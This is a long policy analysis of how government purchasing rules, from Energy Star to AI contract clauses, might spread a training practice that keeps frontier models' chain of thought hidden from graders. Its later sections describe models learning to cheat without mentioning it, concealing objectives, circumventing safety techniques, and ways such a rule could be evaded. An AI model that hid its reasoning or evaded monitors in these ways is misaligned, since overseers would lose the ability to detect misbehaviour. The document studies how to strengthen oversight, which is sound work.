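Manufacturers were free to drop the Energy Star label, but many had already paid to qualify for it. If the label disappeared, a manufacturer that had designed an efficient refrigerator couldn't recover the development cost, and customers would find it harder to tell its product from a less efficient one. The manufacturer could also lose the price premium that Houde found for certified models. A firm that joined in 1993 to keep its federal sales could therefore have good commercial reasons to stay in 2025, even if the government had stopped asking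 for the label.

The logo is also familiar to almost 90 percent of Americans, and a replacement would have to build that recognition from nothing. ASHRAE (2026), a society of heating and cooling engineers, and 29 other organisations told Congress in a letter that Americans bought more than 300 million Energy Star products in 2021. Builders completed about 320,000 Energy Star homes in 2024, equal to more than a fifth of all housing starts.

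Other organisations had built the label into their own programs and rules. Utilities have used it to decide which products qualify for a rebate, and ENERGY STAR (2025) publishes its current and upcoming specifications for efficiency program planners. Without a common specification, each utility would have to write its own or find another.

Building owners use Portfolio Manager, a free Energy Star tool, to track their buildings' energy and water use. It is used in more than 330,000 buildings containing nearly a quarter of the country's commercial floor space, according to BOMA (2026), the association of building owners and managers. Many local governments require owners to report their energy use and rely on the tool's data. When closure seemed possible, Buildings' *What's Happening with ENERGY STAR?* advised managers to check which of their reports, local obligations and pending LEED applications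 used Energy Star data. So for many owners Energy Star was not entirely voluntary, and closing it would have made it harder to obey other laws.

Some supporters had narrower interests. UL Solutions, one of the organisations behind the ASHRAE letter, earns money by testing products. ASA, a trade association for plumbing and heating suppliers, welcomed a voluntary label in *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026) but warned against turning it into "a vehicle for expanded federal control". Firms that fear regulation find a label they can decline much more attractive than a minimum standard.

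Neither the ASHRAE letter nor BOMA's statement mentions federal purchasing, which suggests that the label's value to these groups came mostly from private customers and local rules. The omission doesn't prove that government purchasing had stopped mattering, because lobbyists had good reason to talk about household bills instead.

### The case for ending or privatising it

The calls to end or privatise the program came mostly from conservative and libertarian groups, such as the Heritage Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of Heritage told NPR, in the article published by KIOS, that Consumer Reports already rates many kinds of products without government help. She argued that a private company would provide Energy Star's information if people found it useful.

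This argument has some merit. Private laboratories already do the efficiency testing, and the GAO's gas-powered alarm clock showed that a government-run label can be unreliable. But Consumer Reports itself signed the letter asking Congress to keep funding Energy Star. A private label would also need income, probably from fees on manufacturers, and Houde's work suggests that manufacturers would pass those fees on to customers. Several companies might also offer labels, leaving customers to work out which one to trust.

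The administration also objected that efficiency rules raise costs and limit choice. That is an argument against minimum standards, and applies poorly to a label that manufacturers and customers can ignore.

Zeldin also questioned the program's benefits. The EPA credits Energy Star with saving Americans more than $500 billion in energy costs since 1992. At a congressional hearing in May 2025, Zeldin said he expected to find his own agency "taking credit for a heck of a lot more than they should". The EPA later declined to say whether he had investigated. The figure, which EPA staff had supported with five pages of technical notes, stayed on the agency's website.

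Zeldin's question was reasonable, since some customers would have bought efficient products without the label. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the EPA's latest annual figures, 520 billion kilowatt-hours and $42 billion on utility bills in 2020, as savings by the program's participants, which may include savings the program didn't cause. The figures were more than five years old by the time Congress was deciding on the program's future.

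Some supporters were careless with the numbers. The president of the Alliance to Save Energy said that $32 million a year in federal money saved families over $40 billion, "a return of $350 for every federal dollar", but $40 billion divided by $32 million is $1,250. ASME cites a stakeholder estimate of about $900.

Even so, the EPA's estimate would have to be far too high for the program to be a bad use of public money. If Energy Star caused only 1 percent of the $42 billion, it would still save $420 million a year, nearly 13 times its budget. Any extra that customers paid for efficient products would have to be subtracted from that, but the dispute is mainly about the size of the benefit.

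### A label that stops improving

Energy Star survived with fewer staff. The EPA's workforce fell from 16,155 at the start of 2025 to 12,448 in July, and the losses included some Energy Star staff. Ben Evans of the U.S. Green Building Council said this had slowed the certification of new products, though he gave no figures and the EPA would not say how many Energy Star staff were left. The Department of Energy had lost about 11 percent of its workforce. Customers probably noticed little, because products certified earlier were still on sale.

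The specifications may be a bigger problem. According to the agencies' transition plan, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the EPA has not "engaged in updating specifications since early 2025". A few changes were already scheduled, such as a stricter furnace specification due to take effect in July 2026. But if the other specifications don't change, manufacturers will have little reason to improve products that already qualify, as the refrigerator market showed. Section 104 would also become easier to satisfy every year, as more ordinary products met the label's requirements.

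The minimum standards beneath the label may change as well. In June 2026, the Department of Energy announced a proposal to end mandates for home appliances and equipment (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). Energy Star's appliance specifications build on those standards, so without them the department would need a new baseline for deciding what counts as efficient. But the label could also become more useful, because customers would have more inefficient products to avoid.

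### Why the label outlasted the orders

Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, but he needed Congress to repeal section 104 or the law that established Energy Star. Private users then gave Congress a reason to protect the program's budget. Neither the statutes nor these users' support would probably have been enough alone. The statutes did not specify how many people should run Energy Star, and agencies had ignored section 104 for years with few consequences. Manufacturers and building owners could lobby for the program, but only Congress could order the EPA to spend money on it.

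Statutory protection is not permanent either. The officials rewriting the FAR say they will recommend changes to the laws behind it, and a future Congress could enact them.

Energy Star's survival also doesn't show whether private customers keep buying a green product after the government stops requiring it, because that requirement never lapsed. WaterSense and Safer Choice would be a better test. Both were dropped from federal purchasing rules in 2025, so a researcher could compare their private sales before and after the change with sales of similar products. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet.

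## How does the market for frontier AI models differ from these markets?

Energy Star survived 2025 largely because manufacturers and building owners had their own reasons to keep it. A purchasing norm for frontier AI models would probably need similar private support, because developers earn little from governments. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of annual revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The figure comes from the prospectus (the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public) that Anthropic filed in October 2026.

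Six conditions help explain why some purchasing requirements reached private customers and others did not: the government's share of sales, the number of sellers, whether private buyers benefit from the feature, whether its cost comes once or with every unit, how easily a seller can make a separate government version, and whether an outsider can test for the feature. The table compares four earlier markets with a training practice meant to make scheming in AI models less likely or easier to catch. The row for cars describes the airbag order of the 1980s.

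| Market | Government's share of sales | Sellers | Do private buyers gain? | Cost of complying | Separate government version | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1993 | 5–10% | Dozens | A little, but few asked | Close to zero per unit | Possible, but saved almost nothing | Yes, with a power meter |
| Standby power, 2001 | 0.5–5%, by assumption | Dozens | About $10 over a device's life | Usually $1 or less per unit | Possible, but saved almost nothing | Yes, with a power meter |
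| Green buildings, California | About 11% of LEED registrations | Many | Yes, through higher rents | About $33,000 per project, plus any dearer materials | Every building is separate anyway | Design yes, energy use less often |
| Cars with airbags, 1985 | About 0.05% | A few | Yes, but carmakers doubted they would pay | About $1,050 per car, perhaps $200 at scale | Easy, and Ford made one | Yes, in a crash test |
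| Frontier models, 2026 | Under 1% at Anthropic | A few | Uncertain | Partly once per model, partly with every use | Cheap by adjusting a finished model, expensive by training another | Only with access to the developer |

The market for frontier models is more like the market for airbags than the market for sleep modes. Governments buy a tiny share of what frontier developers sell, and it isn't clear how much private buyers would gain from safer training, so Simcoe and Toffel's warning against extending their California findings applies here. The main reason for hope is cost, because a developer can train a model once and sell it to everyone.

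### How small is the government's share?

AI companies usually publicise a run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company annualises 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, and says no outside party has verified the internal data behind the figure. Its recorded revenue is lower, at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. For all of 2025 it was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not of the quarterly ones.

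OpenAI's figures are less certain because its prospectus is still confidential. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion in September. Investors had calculated $70 billion by applying Anthropic's method to OpenAI, which counts revenue differently. The $20 billion error was 200 times as large as a government contract worth $100 million a year.

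There is even less information about what governments pay. The clearest public figure for OpenAI is the $200 million ceiling on an agreement it signed with the US Defense Department in June 2025, though the department may have spent less. Anthropic's "less than 1 percent" means less than $46 million if it refers to 2025, or less than about $350 million if it refers to the 12 months to September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company took in $35 billion in those 12 months. Anthropic's federal sales have probably fallen since February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models.

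Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from governments. That is about 0.15 percent of the $65 billion run rate that Anthropic reported at the end of July. If public and private sales are equally profitable, a training practice that drives away more than about 0.15 percent of private sales costs the developer more than its government business is worth. The table shows results for other values of both numbers.

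| Government revenue a year | Total of $50 billion (OpenAI, September) | Total of $65 billion (Anthropic, July) | Total of $81 billion (Anthropic, October) | Total of $300 billion (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| $100 million | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 1.0% | 0.77% | 0.62% | 0.17% |
| $5 billion | 10% | 7.7% | 6.2% | 1.7% |

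To match 5 percent, the low end of the federal share of computer purchases in 1993, governments would have to spend about $4 billion a year with Anthropic alone. That amount would grow with the company's revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on computing. At $300 billion, a 5 percent share would be $15 billion.

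### What would a developer choose?

In the seller's-choice calculation, a computer maker's cost of complying everywhere was mostly the cost of parts. An AI developer's cost may be mostly lost private sales, if the practice makes its model less capable or delays its release.

Suppose a developer has $81 billion in annual revenue, including $100 million from governments, and keeps half its revenue as profit. Its government contracts then earn it $50 million a year in profit. Applying the practice would cost $20 million. The developer might be able to create a separate government version for another $5 million by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If that isn't enough, it would have to train a second model from scratch for $500 million. Apart from the revenue, these figures are invented.

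| Private sales lost | Comply everywhere | Fine-tuned government version | Decline government business | Cheapest option | Cheapest if fine-tuning is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $25 million | $50 million | Comply everywhere | Comply everywhere |
| 0.05% | $40 million | $25 million | $50 million | Government version | Comply everywhere |
| 0.5% | $222 million | $25 million | $50 million | Government version | Decline |

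If fine-tuning works, private customers get the practice only if it reduces the developer's sales by less than about 0.01 percent. If fine-tuning doesn't work, that limit rises to about 0.07 percent, above which the developer stops selling to the government.

If the practice instead raised private sales by just 0.05 percent, the extra profit would cover the $20 million, and the developer would have reason to adopt it even without government purchases. So even when fine-tuning is no substitute, government purchasing changes the decision only if the practice's effect on private sales falls between a 0.05 percent gain and a 0.07 percent loss.

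No AI company can forecast its sales that precisely. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI. thezvi attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with their rivals, though he notes that others blame the season. If he is right, modest differences in quality can affect sales far more than any government contract does. A practice that made a model even slightly worse could lose its developer a lot of revenue, so the effect on performance matters much more to the developer's choice than whether governments spend $100 million or $500 million.

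Some practices also add to the cost of running a model. If Delaney, Guest and Araujo are right that unreadable reasoning may be cheaper, keeping it readable could add to the cost of every query. Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That increase implies a total of about $18.8 billion. If readable reasoning added 1 percent to that total, it would cost about $188 million over the nine months, while a government spending $100 million a year would have paid $75 million.

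### One training run for every customer

Careful training need not make each copy of an AI model more expensive, whereas an airbag adds to the cost of building every car. If a developer changes its main training run to satisfy a government, every bank and household that uses the model also gets the change. Chip sets with built-in power management had a similar effect on computers in 1993.

This makes Tillipman's argument about federal spending power more plausible than the government's tiny share suggests. The government only has to make one change worthwhile, not pay for every copy. If that change is cheap and doesn't hurt performance, $50 million in profit may be enough.

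A rule that covers only some of a model's users can end up affecting all of them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint reports that Anthropic disabled them for all its customers, including those it could still serve, to be sure of complying, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. But this was a legal order backed by penalties, whereas a developer that dislikes a purchasing requirement can decline the contract.

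The small number of developers should also help. The ethanol policy depended on the owners of many thousands of filling stations, whereas an AI norm would need only a few companies to agree. These companies watch one another closely, so if two of them adopted a practice and sold more as a result, the others would notice quickly.

However, when a market has few sellers, each has more reason to worry about going first. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does so. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of some models to compete with cheaper alternatives, and mentions a growing field of Chinese rivals. A purchasing requirement would apply to every developer that wants the contract, but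 a competitor that doesn't want it could skip the required practice and offer private customers a better or cheaper model.

### A separate model for the government

Developers can make a separate version of a model for the government, and at least one already has. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that were less likely than its ordinary models to refuse to work with classified material. Private customers did not need this change, so Anthropic had no reason to give it to them. A developer could also meet a government safety requirement only in its government version if it thought private customers would dislike the result.

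A split product line, with safer models sold only to the government, would be more damaging than it was for computers. An office computer without a sleep mode mostly wastes its owner's electricity, but a scheming model in a private company could harm people who have never dealt with the developer. Buying a safer version for itself would give the government little protection.

Whether fine-tuning is a real alternative depends on when in training the practice applies. Fine-tuning can change how a finished model responds, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. But a developer cannot start following the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation on written reasoning once the model is trained. If it has already trained the reasoning to "look nice", it would probably struggle to undo the effect for one customer. It would have to train a separate model from an earlier stage of training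 or follow the recommendation for all its customers.

Practices of this kind are therefore the most likely to spill over, provided they are cheap. If they are expensive, the developer will give up the government's business, as in the bottom row of the calculation. A government that wants to influence private models should prefer requirements that a seller cannot meet with a small adjustment at the end, even though sellers are most likely to refuse them.

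Developers use some models internally without ever selling them. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express. The company warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) in such internal work could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). None of the earlier markets had this problem, because products such as refrigerators did not help to design their successors. A requirement that covers only the model a government buys would leave the developer free to use a riskier one internally. To prevent this, the government would have to set conditions for how the company trains all its models, which is much more than most agencies ask of a supplier.

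### Do private customers want the same thing?

Private demand could make up for the government's small share of the market. A business that lets a model write its software or handle its accounts has an interest in knowing that the model does not pursue hidden aims. If such customers asked for the same assurance as a government, the developer would have to consider much more than its revenue from government contracts.

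In the 12 months through September, about 250 customers each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic, according to EconoTimes. Together they must have spent at least $2.5 billion, or about 7 percent of its revenue. That is similar to the federal government's share of computer purchases when Clinton signed his order. The registry that Apple left in 2012 also had influence because of buyers' combined spending, since many universities and companies used it as well as the government.

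It would help if large companies could cite an existing government requirement instead of each deciding which training practices to ask for, much as property developers could cite LEED instead of writing their own green building standard.

But customers may never ask about training practices, just as computer buyers did not ask about energy use although they paid the electricity bills. A training practice is harder to understand than a sleep mode, and a customer may not notice its effect in daily work. OpenAI has more than one billion weekly users and more than two million business customers, according to Financial Express, and most of them probably choose a model for its price and usefulness. Businesses may also be satisfied with other protections, such as limits on what a model can access, that don't require the developer to change its training.

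Customers also receive only part of the benefit of preventing AI accidents. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. If so, the victims' losses could exceed what the developer or its customers would pay, and neither has enough reason to spend what prevention is worth to everyone else. Efficient appliances reduced pollution for people who had not bought them, but they also lowered the buyer's own bills, whereas a practice that prevents rare, very large accidents may give a customer little visible benefit in an ordinary year.

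### Could an outsider check?

A buyer can check an appliance's energy use with a power meter but can't observe how an AI model was trained, because training takes place inside the developer's systems and ends before the buyer sees the model. An outside tester can observe what the finished model does, but two models trained very differently could behave alike in the test. To verify how a model was trained, a buyer needs the developer's records or someone inside the company.

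Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which could provide a check similar to the independent laboratory tests that Energy Star adopted in 2010. The evaluators would need access to the right parts of the training process, and a government would need to be able to rely on their reports. Otherwise the government would be taking the developer's word, as Energy Star took an applicant's word when it approved a gas-powered alarm clock.

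AI models could also become harder to check as they improve, which refrigerators did not. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company says its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". This is a reason to require developers to follow a practice as well as pass a test, since their records can show what they did even when nobody fully trusts the model's behaviour in the test. But there is also reason to worry about those records, because models now do a growing part of the research and programming the records describe.

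### Who can do without whom?

Trump's order of February 2026 was an unusually direct test of how much Anthropic needed federal business. The order followed a dispute over military use of the company's models, and the Defense Department also designated the company a supply-chain risk. In early March, just after the designation, Anthropic's revenue run rate was a little over $19 billion, according to *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026). By the end of October it was $81 billion. The company might have grown even faster without the dispute, but it more than quadrupled its sales while in open conflict with the government. Some companies could not take that risk. SpaceX, for example, told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business.

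The government also found that it could rely less on Anthropic. In June, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, Fortune (2026) reports. That is the department's own figure, and it means up to a third had not moved after more than three months. Replacing one developer is also much easier than replacing all of them. If every leading developer refused the same purchasing condition, an agency would have to drop the condition or use a less capable model. The federal officials who planned to keep buying Macs in 2012 put the product ahead of the purchasing rule, even though their choice was much less painful.

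But the government can affect a developer's private sales without being an important customer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protections in their contracts. If the dispute reduced private sales by 1 percent from the October run rate, Anthropic would lose about $800 million a year, several times what governments seem to spend with it. Apple's return to EPEAT suggested that reputation can matter more than the contracts at stake. Anthropic must now also consider public investors, since it listed its shares in November 2026 and reached a market value of about $2 trillion on the first day.

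Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, marked the listing by promising to take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. thezvi is more sceptical and thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A developer that kept Amodei's promise would not follow the seller's-choice calculation. It might adopt an expensive practice that no customer had requested, or reject one that a government demanded.

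## Have government purchasing terms changed AI models, and could they carry a training practice?

The US government has already tried to influence AI models through its purchases. Since July 2025 it has asked for models free of political bias, contract terms that override the developers' own, and Claude without Anthropic's last two limits on military use. None of these demands was about scheming, but developers' responses give some evidence of when a developer changes the model it sells to everyone, makes a government version, changes only its paperwork, or refuses.

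### The order on "unbiased" AI

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, agencies should buy only large language models (AI models that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language) that follow two principles. The model must be truthful when a user asks for facts, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. The order itself may not be neutral. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition of bias relies on the government's own position on disputed issues such as diversity programmes.

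The White House budget office, OMB, gave agencies their instructions in December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires much less of developers than the order suggests. An agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers, which can be a general inbox. An agency that wants more can ask about bias tests or about steps in training that affect accuracy. Where practicable, agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

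A developer could therefore comply mostly with documents it already had. Two developers still published new work on bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, defined political bias and set out a test for it. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that GPT-5 was 30 percent less biased on that test than earlier models. A month later, Anthropic released its own test, on which its latest model matched or beat its competitors. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to political pressure.

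Both companies were describing the models that everyone uses, which looks like spillover. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* predicted that changes made for the government would probably reach the public versions too, because reliably adjusting a model's behaviour is expensive.

The timing makes it hard to give the order credit. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a few weeks after Trump signed, and OpenAI must have done most of the training before he signed. IBM's "green" desktop of 1993, which appeared eight weeks after Clinton's order, raised the same problem. Anthropic had been reporting political bias tests for each new model since February 2025, five months before Trump's order. Private users also have reasons to want even-handed answers. The order may still have led both companies to publish more, or to work harder on later models. To find out, an outsider would have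 to run the same test on models from before and after the order, including models from developers that sell nothing to the American government.

Agencies did not wait for proof of compliance either. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that GSA added the three companies' products to its main purchasing schedule in August 2025. Officials stressed freedom from ideological bias, but OMB did not tell agencies what to ask for until four months later.

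### A clause that changed more than the models did

GSA then drafted its own contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March 2026 draft would have let the government use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the developer's policies. But it specified that the developer did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A seller could have complied by removing filters and instructions for one customer without changing the underlying model.

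The same draft reserved customised models for the government's exclusive use. If an agency had paid a developer to fine-tune a safer version of its model, the developer would have needed written permission to sell that version to a bank. The draft would therefore have required developers to keep separate government and commercial versions, even for the kind of work that might have been worth spreading.

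Contractors objected to much of this. In June GSA dropped the sweeping licence, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft still required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and prohibited developers from introducing partisan bias through training data or fine-tuning. After more than 75 further comments, GSA issued a final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause replaced these requirements with a single duty for contractors to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to be accurate and objective.

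The final clause took effect on 19 October, too recently to show whether any developer has changed a model because of it. So far, sellers have influenced the government more than it has influenced them. EPEAT's clarifications for thin laptops are a reasonable comparison, though civil-liberties groups had also asked for changes to the AI clause. Tillipman, who has argued that federal spending power can make voluntary AI commitments binding, greeted the removal of most of the bias language with "Hallelujah". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, she said the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was.

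Parts of the clause could still be useful for safety. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards, and the government may run its own automated tests for safety as well as bias, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause also uses the word "train", so a federal contract now covers something the developer does before the sale, although "reasonable efforts" is too vague to enforce easily.

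### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department's demand was more specific, and Anthropic refused it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from its court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March 2026.

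Anthropic had first offered this customer different terms, then refused when the terms went too far. Neither decision changed the model that banks and households were using.

The department based the designation on two statutes, and courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one of them. She held that the department could reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but could not punish the company for refusing its demands and criticising it in public, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

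The appeals court split 2–1. The majority pointed to two incidents, one in which researchers at a government agency put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and another in which Anthropic said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions. They held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

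Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings before.

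If the ruling stands, an agency can exclude a developer for training restrictions into its model, even well-meant ones. A rule about how developers grade a model during training is less likely to lead to exclusion, because it does not stop the model from doing any task. But a practice that made models refuse more often might satisfy one agency and lead another to exclude the developer.

The department could insist on its terms because rival suppliers were willing to accept them. By 1 May it had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A government that wanted stricter training could do the same only if at least one capable developer agreed to its terms.

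The designation reached private buyers by a route that green purchasing rules seldom used. Defense contractors cannot use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, so one customer's decision limited what many private firms could buy. The 2007 clause that made contractors use Energy Star equipment at federal facilities was a milder restriction of the same kind. A safety requirement could in principle spread this way, well beyond the government's own spending. GSA has decided against it for now, since its clause does not normally cover AI that contractors use only internally.

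How much the exclusion hurt Anthropic's business is disputed. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Harris and Cho report caution among contractors but also a surge in public use of Claude. Other agencies kept buying. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the company extended its agreement with GSA on 27 October, and that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. Anthropic says use at federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, but this is weak evidence of revenue growth because an earlier offer let federal agencies pay $1 per user.

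The table includes Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic made for national security agencies.

| What the government wanted | Developer's response | Did private customers get a different model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of classified work, by June 2025 | Anthropic made a government version | No |
| "Unbiased" models, July 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic published bias tests; existing documents met most requirements | Possibly, but the work had started earlier |
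| Claude for "all lawful uses", from September 2025 | Anthropic offered looser terms, then refused | No |
| GSA's clause, October 2026 | Contractors got the terms softened | Too early to tell |

The only change that may have reached everyone was one that private users probably wanted anyway, as the seller's-choice calculation would predict. But in these cases the government didn't ask for anything that a developer could provide only by changing its main training run, so they don't show how developers would respond to such a request.

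### Writing the rule

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader reads the reasoning and marks down any mention of cheating, the model may learn either not to cheat or to cheat without mentioning it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct reward for concealment, so people who later monitor the reasoning have a better chance of spotting misbehavior.

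This training practice is a promising candidate for a purchasing requirement because a leading developer says it already follows it, and because developers can't add it after training. The one-watt programme is a useful guide to the details of such a requirement. FEMP had to define standby power, decide which products to cover, collect figures from manufacturers and set limits that enough suppliers could meet.

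One possible rule would bar any automated grader whose score affects training from receiving the model's chain of thought, but it would need to list which borderline cases it allows. For example, a program that penalises very long reasoning needs only the length of the reasoning, not its content. Another might penalise switching between languages, which makes the reasoning easier for people to follow but still rewards how it looks. The rule would also have to cover human graders, or a developer could hire people to do what the software may not.

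A developer could also shape a model's reasoning by training it to imitate examples whose reasoning looks harmless. Even if no grader saw the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, the model might learn much the same thing as if one had. A workable rule would therefore also need to restrict selecting training examples by how harmless their reasoning looks.

This rule has a loophole. A model that does not write down its reasoning in words has nothing to keep from the grader, so it passes automatically, just as any machine with a full off switch got a perfect score on FEMP's standby test. Delaney, Guest and Araujo worry about this kind of model. A government would also have to require the model to reason in readable language on difficult tasks, which is harder to define and test.

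Even full compliance would not guarantee honest reasoning. The grader still sees the final answer, and the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that rewards reassuring answers could also make the reasoning more reassuring. The requirement removes one cause of misleading reasoning, but buyers should not treat compliance as proof that the model isn't scheming.

The rule should cover all reinforcement learning that contributed to the delivered model, including any earlier model it started from. If it applied only to the last stage before delivery, a developer could expose the model's reasoning to graders in earlier stages and still pass. If a developer trained on another model's written reasoning, that model's training history matters too. Covering models that the developer uses only internally would give more protection, but agencies would find it harder to justify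 as a condition of buying something else.

FEMP usually looked for at least three suppliers before it set a limit. A statement from OpenAI establishes one supplier. Before issuing a rule, a government would need to ask the other frontier developers what they show their graders and whether their next model could meet the definition. It could not sensibly apply the rule to models already on sale, because nobody can change how those were trained.

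### Evidence that a buyer could use

The simplest evidence to require is a signed statement. OMB's guidance already tells agencies to make the guidance's requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Similar wording would give a developer a reason to be careful about what it signed. But a seller's statement is weak evidence if nobody checks it, as the GAO showed when it obtained Energy Star certification for a fictitious gas-powered alarm clock.

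Developers' summary documents often describe training, and OMB allows agencies to ask about training steps that bear on accuracy. These documents would help an agency check a training practice a little, but the agency would still be relying on the developer's own account.

Stronger evidence would come from the training system itself. An auditor could read the code that decides what each grader receives, check who changed it and when, and examine stored copies of the graders' inputs. The auditor could also put a random phrase into the reasoning in a few trial runs and search the graders' inputs for it, since finding it there would show that the reasoning was reaching the graders.

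Random sampling can miss rare violations. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 stored inputs at random and finds no reasoning in any of them. If 0.1 percent of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance of this result would be only about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. But in a training run with 100 million graded attempts, a rate just under 0.1 percent could still mean nearly 100,000 violations. They might all come from one type of task, such as programming, where a developer had set up the grader differently, so the auditor should sample each type of task separately. Sampling also cannot reveal a training run that the developer left out of the records.

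GSA's clause would not provide this evidence. When a system reasons in steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the recorded steps, but MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. The government may run its own tests, but only on the finished model.

Agencies often buy AI through resellers, and OMB acknowledges that what an agency can learn then depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors may be responsible for requirements even when they do not control the model. A reseller cannot know what a grader saw during training, so the developer would have to give the assurance itself, in a form that every reseller could pass on.

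### Who could do the checking?

California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which would help an agency find an auditor and might make it easier to hold bad ones accountable. But a listed auditor may be unable to read training code or may lack permission to enter a developer's systems. The government would still have to specify the inspection and require the developer to allow it.

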